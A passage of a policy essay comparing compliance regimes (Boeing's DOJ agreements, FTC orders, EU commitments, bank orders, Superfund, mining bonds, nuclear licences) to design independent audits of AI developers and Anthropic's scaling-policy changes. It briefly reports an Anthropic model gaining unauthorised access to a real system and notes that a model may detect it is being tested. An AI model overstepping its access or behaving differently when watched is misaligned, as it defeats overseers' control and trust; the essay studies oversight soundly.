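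The department went further in March 2026 with a single policy for all its criminal cases except antitrust. A company that reports its own misconduct and fully cooperates will not get a monitor, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). Companies that narrowly miss the conditions for avoiding a settlement can expect a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, also without a monitor, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The policy rewards companies for coming forward, but it also assumes that a company honest enough to report a crime can be trusted to check that it has fixed the problem.

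### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both planes had new flight-control software that could push the nose down, and the pilots did not know enough about it. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because two of its employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the software.

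On 7 January 2021 Boeing signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement that did not require a monitor. It had to build a programme to prevent and detect fraud, report on its progress, and certify at the end that it had complied. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Boeing's duties would end on 7 January 2024, and prosecutors would then have six months to decide whether it had met them.

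On 5 January 2024, two days before the end of the term, a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing, and that Boeing's workers had opened the panel at the factory the previous September. The fault had therefore existed for more than three months of the term before anyone outside Boeing could see it.

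Prosecutors told the court on 14 May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce its compliance programme well enough. They did not base this finding on the missing bolts. They later specified that Boeing had not sufficiently connected the programme to its safety and quality work. No one can know whether they would have reached the same conclusion without the accident, but Boeing had no monitor who could have told prosecutors about weaknesses earlier.

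A finding of breach allowed prosecutors to pursue the original charge. This had rarely happened before. The telecoms company Ericsson broke a 2019 agreement over bribery and later pleaded guilty to the deferred charges, according to Mondaq. Boeing also agreed to plead guilty, in July 2024, and to accept three years of probation with an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, objecting to a diversity provision in the selection of the monitor and to the court's small role in choosing and supervising the monitor.

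The two sides then negotiated a much lighter arrangement. Under the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), signed in May, prosecutors would drop the charge. Boeing would pay a further $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and spend at least $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. Instead of a monitor, it would hire an "independent compliance consultant" for two years. Boeing picks the consultant, subject to the department's approval, and the two write the work plan together. According to Gibson Dunn's comparison, Boeing may reject the consultant's recommendations if it gives a reason, whereas a company with a monitor must adopt the monitor's recommendations unless it persuades prosecutors otherwise.

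Prosecutors can extend the new agreement by up to a year if Boeing knowingly breaks a term or leaves a duty unfinished. They can end it early if the reporting is no longer needed and Boeing has met its other duties. Within 30 days after the term ends, Boeing's chief executive and chief compliance officer must certify the company's compliance, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify its disclosures. Knowingly making a false certification would be a crime. If Boeing breaks the agreement, prosecutors can bring back the old charge, even if the time limit for prosecution ran out after the agreement was signed.

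The department defended the outcome by citing Boeing's improvements and the FAA's closer oversight since the accident. O'Connor doubted that dropping the charge served the public interest, but he dismissed the case in November 2025 because he thought he lacked the power to refuse.

*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), by the families' lawyer, complains that judges told the families they were too early in 2023 and too late in 2026. The complaint is largely fair. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) explains that such agreements are contracts and that Boeing's breach had freed the department from the first one, so challenging it was pointless. The court also held that prosecutors had consulted the families properly about the second agreement, and that it had no power to review the dismissal. It refused to rehear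 the case in May, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

Boeing served three years without a monitor and broke its agreement, then ended up with a consultant for two years. An extension clause gives a party little reason to comply if the other side would rather negotiate a new deal than use the clause. The six-month review period worked better because it let prosecutors act on what they learned after Boeing's duties had ended. This matters in AI too, since Anthropic discovered only in the summer of 2026 that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a real system in January.

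### Integrity agreements in health care

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services can exclude a company from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, for committing fraud. Few hospitals or drug makers could survive exclusion. Companies that settle fraud cases therefore often sign a corporate integrity agreement, in which they accept several years of outside review and the inspector general gives up the power to exclude them over the past conduct.

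The usual term is five years. The company hires and pays an independent review organisation, often an accounting or consulting firm, to test its work every year. At a hospital, the reviewers might check a random sample of 100 bills each year. If all 100 are correct, that shows only that the error rate is probably below 3%, by the same arithmetic that applies to clean runs of an AI model. After five years without an error, the rate is probably below 0.6%, if the hospital's billing has not changed.

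The inspector general can reject a reviewer that lacks skill or independence. When a company has harmed patients, the inspector general usually chooses a monitor itself. Choosing the outsider matters most when the harm is physical, and the AI risks that METR and SecureBio study also involve physical harm.

The standard agreement does not allow early release for good performance, and the term does not lengthen automatically after a violation. The company pays fixed daily fines for missed duties and risks exclusion for a serious breach. Compliance officers and senior managers certify compliance each year. The company's duties end after the fifth year, but the inspector general keeps its enforcement powers for up to 120 days after receiving the last report and any further material it asks for. This period serves the same purpose as the six months in Boeing's first agreement.

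The inspector general does exclude companies that breach their integrity agreements, but this can take years. The management company of Small Smiles, a chain of children's dental clinics, signed an agreement in 2010 after allegations of unnecessary treatment. The inspector general excluded the company in 2014 for breaches that included failing to report serious problems with care and submitting a false certificate from its compliance officer.

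Large companies rarely face exclusion, because patients would lose their medicines. Pfizer signed integrity agreements in 2002, 2004, 2009 and 2018. Its illegal marketing of the painkiller Bextra, which led to the 2009 settlement, overlapped with the earlier agreements. A company can apparently complete an agreement's paperwork while another part of its business breaks the same laws.

The inspector general also publishes the names of companies that settle fraud cases but refuse an integrity agreement the office thinks necessary. The AI equivalent would be a public list of developers that had declined an audit, but no public body currently has the job of keeping one.

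### Twenty years under the Federal Trade Commission

An FTC order normally lasts 20 years, under a policy the agency adopted in 1995. Older orders were often permanent, and businesses complained that some still covered products and rivals that no longer existed. A company under an order must obey it for the whole term, and the FTC can seek a civil penalty for each violation.

Under the standard wording, an FTC order ends 20 years after it is issued or 20 years after the government last files a court complaint alleging a violation, whichever is later. If the court dismisses the complaint or finds no violation, the original end date applies again. A company that breaks the order in its nineteenth year may therefore be bound by it for another 20 years.

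In privacy and data-security cases, the order usually requires an outside assessor to report every two years. Under an order it accepted in 2012, Facebook chose and paid PwC as its assessor. PwC completed its assessment for the two years to February 2017 on time and found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. It missed that an app developer had passed data on tens of millions of users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, although Facebook learned of this during those two years.

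In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and accepted a new 20-year order, which took effect in 2020. The assessor must now do its own fact-finding and testing instead of relying mainly on what managers tell it, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Facebook's chief executive must personally certify compliance every quarter. In effect, the FTC conceded that a long term achieves little if the company picks a reviewer who mostly reads its statements.

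A company that wants release before the 20 years are up can ask the FTC to reopen the order under section 5(b) of the FTC Act. Rule 2.51 of the agency's procedures sets out the steps:

1. The company files a request with evidence that changes in law or fact have removed the need for the order or made it unfair or harmful to competition, or that the public interest requires a change.
2. The FTC publishes the request and normally takes comments for 30 days.
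3. The FTC decides within 120 days of the filing.

The public comments are the best part of this procedure because they let competitors, customers and former employees tell the agency things that the company left out. Prosecutors ended Glencore's monitorship without giving anyone that opportunity.

The FTC can also reopen a 20-year order on its own initiative and end it early. In December 2025 it set aside an order it had made final a year earlier against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The agency now thought that its original complaint was legally inadequate and that the order burdened AI innovation. Critics of the complaint had made much the same objections in 2024, so the reversal was more than a favour to the industry.

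### Offers that become binding in Europe

The European Commission's system is the closest to an AI developer's situation because it starts with a company's voluntary offer. When the Commission investigates a company under competition law and intends to order it to stop a practice, the company can offer commitments that address the Commission's concerns. Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission make those commitments binding without deciding whether the company broke the law.

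Before the European Commission makes a company's commitments binding, it must publish a summary and give outsiders at least a month to comment. Companies often have to improve their offers afterwards. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked the public to comment on a draft of its 2026 agreements, and a month of comments might have revealed that the agreements lacked rules on early exit.

Article 9 lets the Commission set a period for commitments but does not specify its length. Amazon's 2022 commitments on how it treats independent sellers last seven years for some parts and five for others. Apple's 2024 commitments to open the iPhone's payment chip to rival services last ten years. In both cases an outside trustee monitors compliance. The company typically proposes and pays the trustee, and the Commission must approve the choice.

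The Commission can reopen a case if the facts behind its decision change materially, if the commitments are breached, or if the parties provided incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The last ground would suit audits well. If a developer was released from its commitments because it left transcripts out of the evidence, the auditor could reopen the decision without having to show that any current safeguard had failed.

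The Commission can also fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide yearly turnover for a breach, without first proving the original competition case. In 2009, Microsoft promised to show European users of Windows a choice of web browsers for five years. A 2011 update dropped the choice screen, and about 15 million users did not see it over the next 14 months. Microsoft blamed a technical error, and the Commission fined it €561 million in 2013. The Commission had left Microsoft to report on its own compliance, which the competition commissioner later admitted was naive.

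Companies make these offers because they face a prohibition and possibly a fine if they refuse. An AI developer's public pledge has no such threat behind it. Under Article 9, a voluntary promise can become enforceable, but only if an authority already has a legal case against the company.

### Bank orders and Wells Fargo

Bank regulators usually set no end date for their orders. An order from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, stays in force until the OCC ends it. Banks pay for the examiners who check their progress, through fees to the OCC, but cannot choose or dismiss them. This suggests that a developer's power to end the contract threatens an AI auditor's independence more than the developer's payments do.

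Anthropic compared its evaluators to these resident examiners, but the two arrangements end differently. Examiners stay after a bank satisfies an order because their presence never depended on the order.

The OCC has recently changed its standard for ending an order. In December, the OCC (2025) stated that it ended an enforcement action when the bank had complied with every article in it, or when the remaining articles had become outdated or moved into a new action. The OCC's staff manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), dated 27 August, requires only "substantial compliance", so an order can end once the bank has cured the problem in substance, even if some minor requirements remain unmet. The OCC can also end an order that it considers unnecessary or outdated.

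Examiners mark each article of an order as in compliance or not, and they can withdraw a mark of compliance while the order is in force. They mark an article as in compliance only if the bank has made the correction and they have confirmed that it works. But if the bank's internal audit department has a satisfactory rating, examiners must now rely substantially on its work. They also cannot require the bank to add a check that the correction works to an internal audit just so that they can rely on it.

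There are good arguments for this. Under the earlier standard, one unfinished policy document might have kept a bank under an order, and a competent internal audit team knows the bank's systems better than an outside examiner does. But when a bank's controls fail, its internal audit team may have missed the failure too. An AI auditor that copied the rule would accept the developer's own tests of a fix as long as the developer's testing team had a good record. METR and Redwood had to do something close to this with OpenAI's patches.

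An individual order can be stricter than the manual. The OCC's order against TD Bank requires every correction to be verified and allows "sufficient passage of time" for the bank to show that the corrections last, so TD cannot satisfy it with a well-timed demonstration. The OCC could still end the order on the ground that it is no longer needed.

The OCC must publish formal orders and their terminations. Informal agreements are usually secret, and a bank generally may not reveal that it has one. This secrecy is a strange model for AI audits, where the public has no regulator to rely on.

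Wells Fargo is the best-known case of a company kept under restriction until it improved. To meet sales targets, its staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises the bank's parent company, barred it from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets until it had improved its governance and risk management and an outside firm had reviewed the changes. The review was originally due by the end of September 2018.

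The cap lasted more than seven years. The bank changed chief executive twice in 2019, but the Fed did not accept that the repairs were complete. The Fed allowed one exception in April 2020, when the cap was restricting the bank's lending to small businesses during the pandemic. It exempted those loans from the cap but kept the bank's other obligations in place.

On 3 June 2025 the Fed lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap after reviewing the bank's work, the outside assessments and the Fed's own findings, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025). Particle's *Federal Reserve Removes $1.95 Trillion Asset Cap on Wells Fargo* reported that the Fed kept other parts of the order in force. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, credited focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision, and warned that all three had to continue, according to Reg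 Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

Two days later, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the Fed a list of penalties the bank had received since 2018, including a $35 million fine over its treatment of investment clients. The Fed had asked whether the bank could now find and manage its own problems, and had never required it to be free of misconduct. A developer and its auditor should agree in advance which of these two tests applies, because a company that finds and manages its own problems can still have incidents.

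### Release by date or by performance

| System | How long | Who picks and pays the outsider | Early release | What extends it | Who certifies the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department settlement | Usually three years or less | Company pays and nominates; department approves | At prosecutors' discretion | Unfinished duties or a breach; prosecutors can also revive the charge | Executives certify; prosecutors decide |
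| Health-care integrity agreement | Usually five years | Company picks and pays; inspector general can object | None in the standard text | Nothing automatic; fines or exclusion instead | Executives certify; inspector general reviews the last report |
| FTC order | 20 years | Company picks and pays; newer orders need FTC approval | Changed law or facts, or the public interest | A court complaint over a violation restarts the 20 years | Nobody; the order expires |
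| Article 9 commitments | Set case by case, often five to ten years | Company proposes and pays; Commission approves | Commission can revise them after a material change | Nothing automatic; reopening or fines instead | Nobody; the commitments expire |
| Bank order | No end date | Regulator's own examiners; bank pays for outside reviews | Order can end if unnecessary or outdated | Continues until the bank complies | Regulator |

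Release by date is attractive because everyone knows what they are agreeing to. A developer is more likely to accept an auditor for two years than until the auditor is satisfied, and an auditor can plan its staffing. The weakness is that time alone proves little. Suppose that a company's controls still do not work, and that on average this causes one publicly visible failure every *m* years. If failures strike at random, the chance of getting through a term of *T* years without one is

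*e*^(−*T*/*m*).

| Term | One visible failure every 4 years | One every 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 47% | 74% |
| 5 years | 29% | 61% |
| 20 years | 1% | 14% |

If companies with broken controls had an incident every four years on average, about 47% of them would complete a three-year term without one. Boeing came within two days of doing so. A final review that caught 80% of broken controls would cut the share that got through to about 9%, if it worked equally well on companies that had avoided an incident. Without a review, the term would have to last more than nine years to bring the share that low. A developer that dislikes long commitments should therefore prefer a short term with a rigorous review at the end.

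Release based on performance also has a weakness, because how firmly the test is applied depends on who judges it. The Fed refused for seven years to release a bank that had every reason to press for it. The Justice Department also claimed to be judging performance when it ended agreements ahead of schedule in 2025. It may have been right, but it published little evidence, and its policy had changed to favour shorter terms. The OCC changed its standard while banks were still trying to meet the old one.

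The two methods also give companies different incentives. A company with a fixed end date gains nothing by finishing early, and may prefer not to look too hard for problems before the term runs out. Wells Fargo lost business every year it was under the cap, so it had reason to finish quickly but not to fake the work, since a failed review would have kept the cap in place. OpenAI and Anthropic could create a weaker version of this incentive by agreeing not to give a model a new capability, such as internet access during training, until the auditor had verified a particular fix.

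The FTC's restarting clock is one way to combine the methods, since the end date stands unless a violation postpones it. If an audit worked the same way, a serious finding left unfixed would automatically extend the term, without a new negotiation like Boeing's, in which the developer could offer something cheaper.

Most of these companies remain under another kind of supervision after one kind ends. The FAA still inspects Boeing's factories, Medicare still checks hospital bills, and examiners still work inside Wells Fargo. If a regulator releases one of them too soon, someone else may notice. When METR leaves Anthropic, no regulator with resident staff will take its place, so an AI auditor has less room for error when it decides that the work is done.

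## Duties that continue after the work is done

Under American environmental and nuclear law, a company can remain responsible for a site for decades after cleaning it up. An audit agreement could likewise use a survival clause to keep some duties in force after the rest of the agreement ends. Unlike the duties that continue after a cleanup, which protect people who live nearby, the surviving duties in OpenAI's published contract excerpts protected OpenAI.

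### Superfund sites

Superfund, created in 1980, is the US federal programme for cleaning up the country's worst toxic sites. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs it, keeps a National Priorities List of the most serious sites, and makes polluters pay where it can.

A site reaches construction completion when crews have built everything the cleanup needs, even if the ground or water is not yet clean. Pumps that treat polluted groundwater might take a year to install and thirty years to clean it. According to EPA's *Superfund* guidance pages, EPA can delete a site from the list only after all the work is complete and the site has met its cleanup goals. Under the federal regulation *Establishing remedial priorities* (eCFR), EPA must first get the state's agreement, take public comments for at least 30 days and answer the significant ones.

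EPA's inspections can continue after either step. If a cleanup leaves behind too much contamination for people to use the land freely, the Superfund law requires a review at least every five years to check that the remedy still protects them. The five years run from the start of the cleanup work, and the reviews can continue after deletion. EPA can order more work at a deleted site without relisting it. After a significant release of pollution, it must relist the site, but it doesn't have to score the danger again first.

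A polluter that settles with the government wants a promise that the government won't sue it again. Congress limited that promise, as EPA (1987) explained in its guidance on these settlements. The promise covers future liability only once EPA has certified that the cleanup is complete, and it generally cannot cover liability from conditions nobody knew about. A clause called a reopener preserves EPA's right to demand further work.

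Under EPA's standard settlement, the agency can reopen a case after certifying the work only if it learns something it did not know at certification, and the new information shows that the cleanup does not protect people or the environment. The settlement treats EPA as having known only what was in its written record at that time. A company therefore gains by disclosing its doubts, because a problem already in the record cannot reopen the case later. An AI developer under the same rule would have a reason to tell its auditor about transcripts it had never searched. The rule would need to protect only clear disclosures, or a developer could hide a flaw in a large volume of logs.

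A company that hid nothing may still have more to do when the science changes. Feltman-Frank (2022) warned that if EPA listed two of the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS as hazardous, companies might face more work at sites where everyone had thought the cleanup was complete. EPA listed both in 2024.

### Ringwood

Ringwood Mines, a 500-acre area of old iron mines in New Jersey, is a cleanup site that was closed and later reopened. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Ford, the local borough and others dumped waste there, including paint sludge. According to EPA's *Ringwood Mines/Landfill* (2006), Ford removed 7,700 cubic yards of sludge and soil in 1987 and 1988 and about 600 more in 1990, and groundwater tests well into the 1990s found no continuing source of pollution. EPA deleted the site from the National Priorities List in November 1994. Nobody had commented on the proposal to delete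 it, according to EPA's notice, *National Oil and Hazardous Substances Pollution Contingency Plan; National Priorities List Update* (1994). Public comment can't help if people with relevant knowledge don't hear about the proposal or don't write in.

New pockets of paint sludge turned up in 1995, 1998 and 2004. Between December 2004 and September 2006 Ford removed another 16,400 tons of sludge and soil, probably more than it had removed before the site closed. State officials also dug out chunks of sludge on or beside three residential properties. EPA put Ringwood back on the list in September 2006, the first time it had relisted a deleted site, according to Rep. Frank Pallone's office (2006).

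Ford and the borough agreed to pay for most of what followed. A settlement that a court approved in 2020 put the cost of cleaning up the soil and fill at about $17.6 million, according to EPA's *Settlement Addresses Groundwater Cleanup at Ringwood Mines/Landfill Superfund Site in New Jersey*. Ford was also to repay about $5.7 million in past federal and state spending, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2019). The final phase, which deals with groundwater, should cost another $3.4 million, according to the Justice Department. The total is nearly $27 million, not counting the cost of the sludge Ford removed before 2006.

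The groundwater tests may have been accurate, but they could not show whether lumps of sludge remained in the woods. Monitoring an AI model can leave the same gap, as Anthropic found when an incident turned up in transcripts that its search had missed. Ford had to return because deletion does not affect a polluter's liability, as the 1994 notice stated. The government was also lucky that Ford was still in business more than thirty years after the dumping.

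### Hazardous-waste landfills

A company applying for a permit to run a hazardous-waste landfill must include plans for closing the site and caring for it afterwards. Under eCFR's *Closure and Post-Closure*, the company and a qualified engineer must certify the closure within 60 days of finishing it. For the next 30 years, the company must monitor the site and maintain the covers and liners that contain the waste.

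The regulator can shorten the 30-year period if, for example, groundwater results show that the site is secure, or extend it if waste might escape. When the period ends, the company and an engineer certify that the company carried out the plan. The deed to the land carries a permanent warning to future buyers. Some of the waste will stay dangerous for much longer than 30 years, so the regulator's power to extend the period probably matters more than its initial length. An AI agreement could likewise set a default period and let a trustee change it for stated reasons.

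### Coal mines

The government does not rely on a coal company still being there at the end. Before it gets a permit, the company must post a bond large enough for the regulator to restore the land itself. It gets the money back in three phases, which eCFR's *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* sets out. Suppose the bond is $10 million and a contractor would charge $1.5 million to replant the land:

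| Phase | What the company has done | Returned | Still held |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Filled the pit, reshaped the land and controlled drainage | $6 million (60%) | $4 million |
| II | Established plants on the land | $2.5 million | $1.5 million |
| III | Finished everything, and the waiting period is over | $1.5 million | Nothing |

Only the 60% is a fixed share. At Phase II the regulator keeps enough to pay a third party to replant, and it returns nothing while too much sediment is still washing off the land into streams. The waiting period is normally five years where average annual rainfall is more than 26 inches and ten years in drier places, according to the Federal Register (1983). It starts after the last year in which the company reseeded, fertilised or irrigated the land, because plants that survive only with help do not prove that the land has recovered.

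States can hold back more. In North Dakota, the company gets 40% of its bond back for reshaping the land and another 20% for replacing the soil (Welch, 2021, *North Dakota's Bond Release Verification Requirements*). The state may return more once plants are established, but it keeps enough to cover replanting until ten years have passed.

To get bond money back at any phase, the company must swear that it has done the work, advertise its application in a local newspaper for four weeks, and write to neighbours and water companies. The regulator then inspects the land, and the landowner may attend. If the company defaults, the regulator takes the bond and uses it to finish the work, and the company still owes any shortfall.

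*Reclamation Bonds* (Early and Gorton, 2022) reports that regulators held about $10.2 billion for coal cleanup in 2017, 76% of it in surety bonds. Under a surety bond, another company, usually an insurer, promises to pay and cannot cancel the bond during its term. If a mining company is financially strong, regulators may also accept a self-bond, which is only the company's own promise to pay. If its finances weaken, the company has 90 days to find a replacement, at a time when nobody wants to sell it one. Several of America's largest coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with self-bonds outstanding.

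### Nuclear plants

A nuclear plant keeps its licence long after it stops producing electricity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ends the licence once the owner has dismantled the plant and surveyed the site. Under eCFR's *Radiological Criteria for License Termination*, the NRC can release the site for any use if the remaining radiation gives an average member of the most exposed group no more than 25 millirem a year, including through drinking water. That is in addition to the roughly 300 millirem a year the average American receives from natural sources. The owner must also reduce the dose further where reasonable and calculate the highest yearly dose over the next thousand years.

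Some owners can meet the limit only by restricting how people use the land. The dose must then stay within 25 millirem while the restrictions work. If they fail, it must normally stay within 100, but the NRC can allow up to 500 if reducing the dose further is impossible, too expensive or harmful. In that case, the owner must provide money for someone else to recheck the site at least every five years. A trust fund for this purpose must be outside the owner's control.

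The NRC assumes that such a fund earns 1% a year above inflation, so paying for a yearly cost *C* forever takes

*C* / 0.01 = 100 × *C*.

A yearly cost of $100,000 therefore needs a fund of $10 million. The same cost for only ten years would need about $950,000.

After ending a licence, the NRC will order more cleanup only if new information shows that the site did not meet the criteria and that the radiation could seriously threaten the public. This protects owners better than Superfund's reopener does. If scientists later decide that 25 millirem is too much, the owner of a site that met the limit does not have to do more cleanup under this rule. AI auditors are still working out what to test for, so an AI agreement should follow Superfund and let new knowledge reopen a finding. To give the developer some certainty, the agreement could limit reopening to serious dangers and a fixed number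 of years.

### Staged release of an AI model

A coal company may not disturb any ground until the regulator has accepted its bond. An agreement about publishing a model's weights likewise needs its safeguards in place before publication, because everyone who downloads the weights has a working copy that the developer cannot recall. A developer that promises to fix a flaw after publication can repair only its own copy.

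The developer could instead release the model in stages. It would first offer the model as a hosted service, which would let it repair a safeguard or switch the model off. It would publish the weights only after the auditor had verified the fixes for serious problems and a waiting period had passed. This would delay researchers who need the weights. A clean record as a hosted service is also weak evidence of how the model will behave once users remove its safeguards, so the auditor would have to test it without them too.

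For a model that stays hosted, the phases can follow the coal rules more closely. Once the auditor had verified the fixes, it could stop its regular checks but keep the right to return during a waiting period. That period would start after the last significant repair, so that a developer couldn't keep patching a weak safeguard and count those months as proof that it worked. Five years would outlast most models, so the length of the period should depend on how many clean runs the auditor needs.

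The 60% figure does not suit AI models well. Filling in a mine is usually expensive, and anyone can see whether the company has done it, so the regulator can safely return most of the money early. An AI model may still have a hidden flaw when the auditor signs off, so a developer should get less back at the start, as coal companies do in North Dakota.

### Inspecting an old model again

Inspecting a model again after release can be useful even though its weights stay the same, because people find new ways around its safeguards, connect it to better tools, and learn to draw out abilities that the first testers missed. These changes can make a model that was safe enough in 2026 more dangerous by 2029.

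Five years between inspections would be too long. If flaws appear at random times and each inspection catches all those that have appeared since the last, a flaw goes uncaught for half the interval on average. That is two and a half years with inspections every five years, and three months with inspections every six months. The agreement should also require an extra inspection when someone publishes a serious new method of attack.

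An auditor needs the developer's cooperation to inspect a hosted model again, so the auditor's right of access must outlast the main agreement. If the developer withdraws the model, it should keep a copy for a few years so that the auditor can compare it with its successors. If the weights are published, the auditor can inspect the model without permission but can only warn people about what it finds. A permanent notice on the download page could list the known flaws, but it would not reach people who got their copy elsewhere.

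### Money for a developer that disappears

If a developer went bankrupt, its hosted model would probably go offline when the company stopped paying for computers. Someone would still need to secure or delete the weights, keep the records and answer reports of harm. An auditor would need a working copy of the model and funding to finish testing, so the money should be in a trust that neither the developer nor its creditors can draw on. The agreement should also give a trustee the right to use the model for testing. This would create a new risk, because the trustee would hold a valuable secret.

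Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. If each inspection cost that much, a deposit covering two a year for three years would be $1.8 million to $3.6 million, which OpenAI or Anthropic could easily set aside. A deposit that pays only for unfinished work should also be easier to defend in court than the exit payments discussed earlier, because it matches a real cost and the developer gets back whatever the auditor doesn't spend.

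The fund would repair less than a coal mine's reclamation bond does. A contractor can fill a pit that someone else dug, but few outsiders could repair another company's model, and nobody can remove every copy of published weights. For published weights, the fund could pay for tests and warnings, or for work on defences against a particular misuse.

### The missing limit

The biggest difference from AI is that the nuclear rule sets a numerical limit. An inspector can measure the radiation, calculate the dose and compare it with 25 millirem, and another inspector should get roughly the same answer. A failure rate calculated from clean runs is less reliable, because it depends on the auditor's choices and because a model, unlike soil, may detect that it is being tested.

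A fixed limit would not prevent every dispute. The NRC first proposed 15 millirem, and EPA disputed its approach, according to an NRC staff paper (1997). EPA warned that it might have to reconsider its policy of keeping NRC sites off the Superfund list. The two agencies could agree on how to measure a site even if they disagreed about the limit. AI auditors would first have to agree on what to measure. Until they do, a developer cannot know in advance exactly what will release it from its duties.

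Engineers can forecast radiation doses for a thousand years because radioactive material decays at a known rate, but nobody can forecast what people will be able to do with a published model in even five years. Any fixed period of care after a model's release is therefore a guess, and the agreement should specify who may extend it.

Ford had to return to Ringwood because the Superfund law made it liable, regardless of what it had promised. An auditor who finds an old flaw in a model may have only the contract to rely on. If the contract has no reopener, a clause that renews the developer's duties when new problems are found, the developer can ignore the finding.

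## When rivals, the law or the owner changes

A developer may sign an audit agreement in good faith and then see a rival overtake it, a legislature pass an audit law, or a buyer bid for the company. Any of these may be a good reason to change the agreement, but could also be an excuse for leaving it. AI developers have reason to expect all three, so none should count as a surprise. Judges similarly tend not to relax a consent decree over changes the parties expected when they signed.

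### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to stop regardless of what rivals did, but a footnote had always allowed exceptions.

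According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, Anthropic widened the exception that let it loosen its restrictions. In 2023 it could do so only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy on, it could do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that it would then press the US government to regulate.

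Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to delay a model in only two situations, both of which depend on rivals. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions match theirs. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

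In the most likely situation, which falls between the two, a few rivals are close behind, at least one is careless or secretive, and Anthropic has no duty to delay. The word "all" makes the second condition especially hard to meet. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of being able to make the argument, the chance that all five could make it would be only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The true chance might be higher because rivals copy each other, but Anthropic would also need strong evidence about safety work that it mostly cannot see.

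Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It said its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but this was not enough to show that they were dangerous, and longer laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had come out. It also said that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that one company might be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards alone. Finally, it argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

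Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. The old pledge had made it more damaging to Anthropic's reputation to release a model without adequate safeguards, and they doubted that a published report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause the same outcry. They also feared that other developers would weaken their promises without copying Anthropic's new disclosures. If the problem was that no company could act alone, they wrote, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. On balance, they still preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They also pointed out that a company that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has a reason to deny that the model has crossed it.

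### Why an audit is easier to keep than a pause

These arguments work for a pause because a pause can let rivals overtake the developer. An audit sets a developer back far less. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the deepest kind costs several million dollars a year, and training continues while the auditor works. Letting six METR employees read its logs will not cause Anthropic to fall behind a rival.

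Audits do have competitive drawbacks. Auditors might leak secrets, a finding might delay a launch, and an audited company's flaws become public while an unaudited rival's stay hidden. The last of these is a real disadvantage, and probably the best argument for making a commitment depend on what rivals do. But a developer that drops its auditor because its rivals are unaudited makes it easier for other developers to refuse one.

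Anthropic's policy seems to reflect this difference, since its section on outside review has no condition about rivals. But the policy requires Anthropic to commission a full outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. In February Anthropic said that its models did not yet require such a review and that it was running pilots. It could therefore have stopped METR's reviews that spring without violating its policy.

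Under a later version, in effect since 29 April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, so a review no longer depends entirely on managers wanting one.

Anthropic can easily change its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and it published five versions between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company can publish the new text on the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Not every change weakened the policy. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it, and under the July version it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases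 the two conditions do not cover. But if an audit promise exists only in the policy, Anthropic can drop it in the next version, whereas it would need METR's consent to rewrite a contract with METR.

### Writing a condition about rivals

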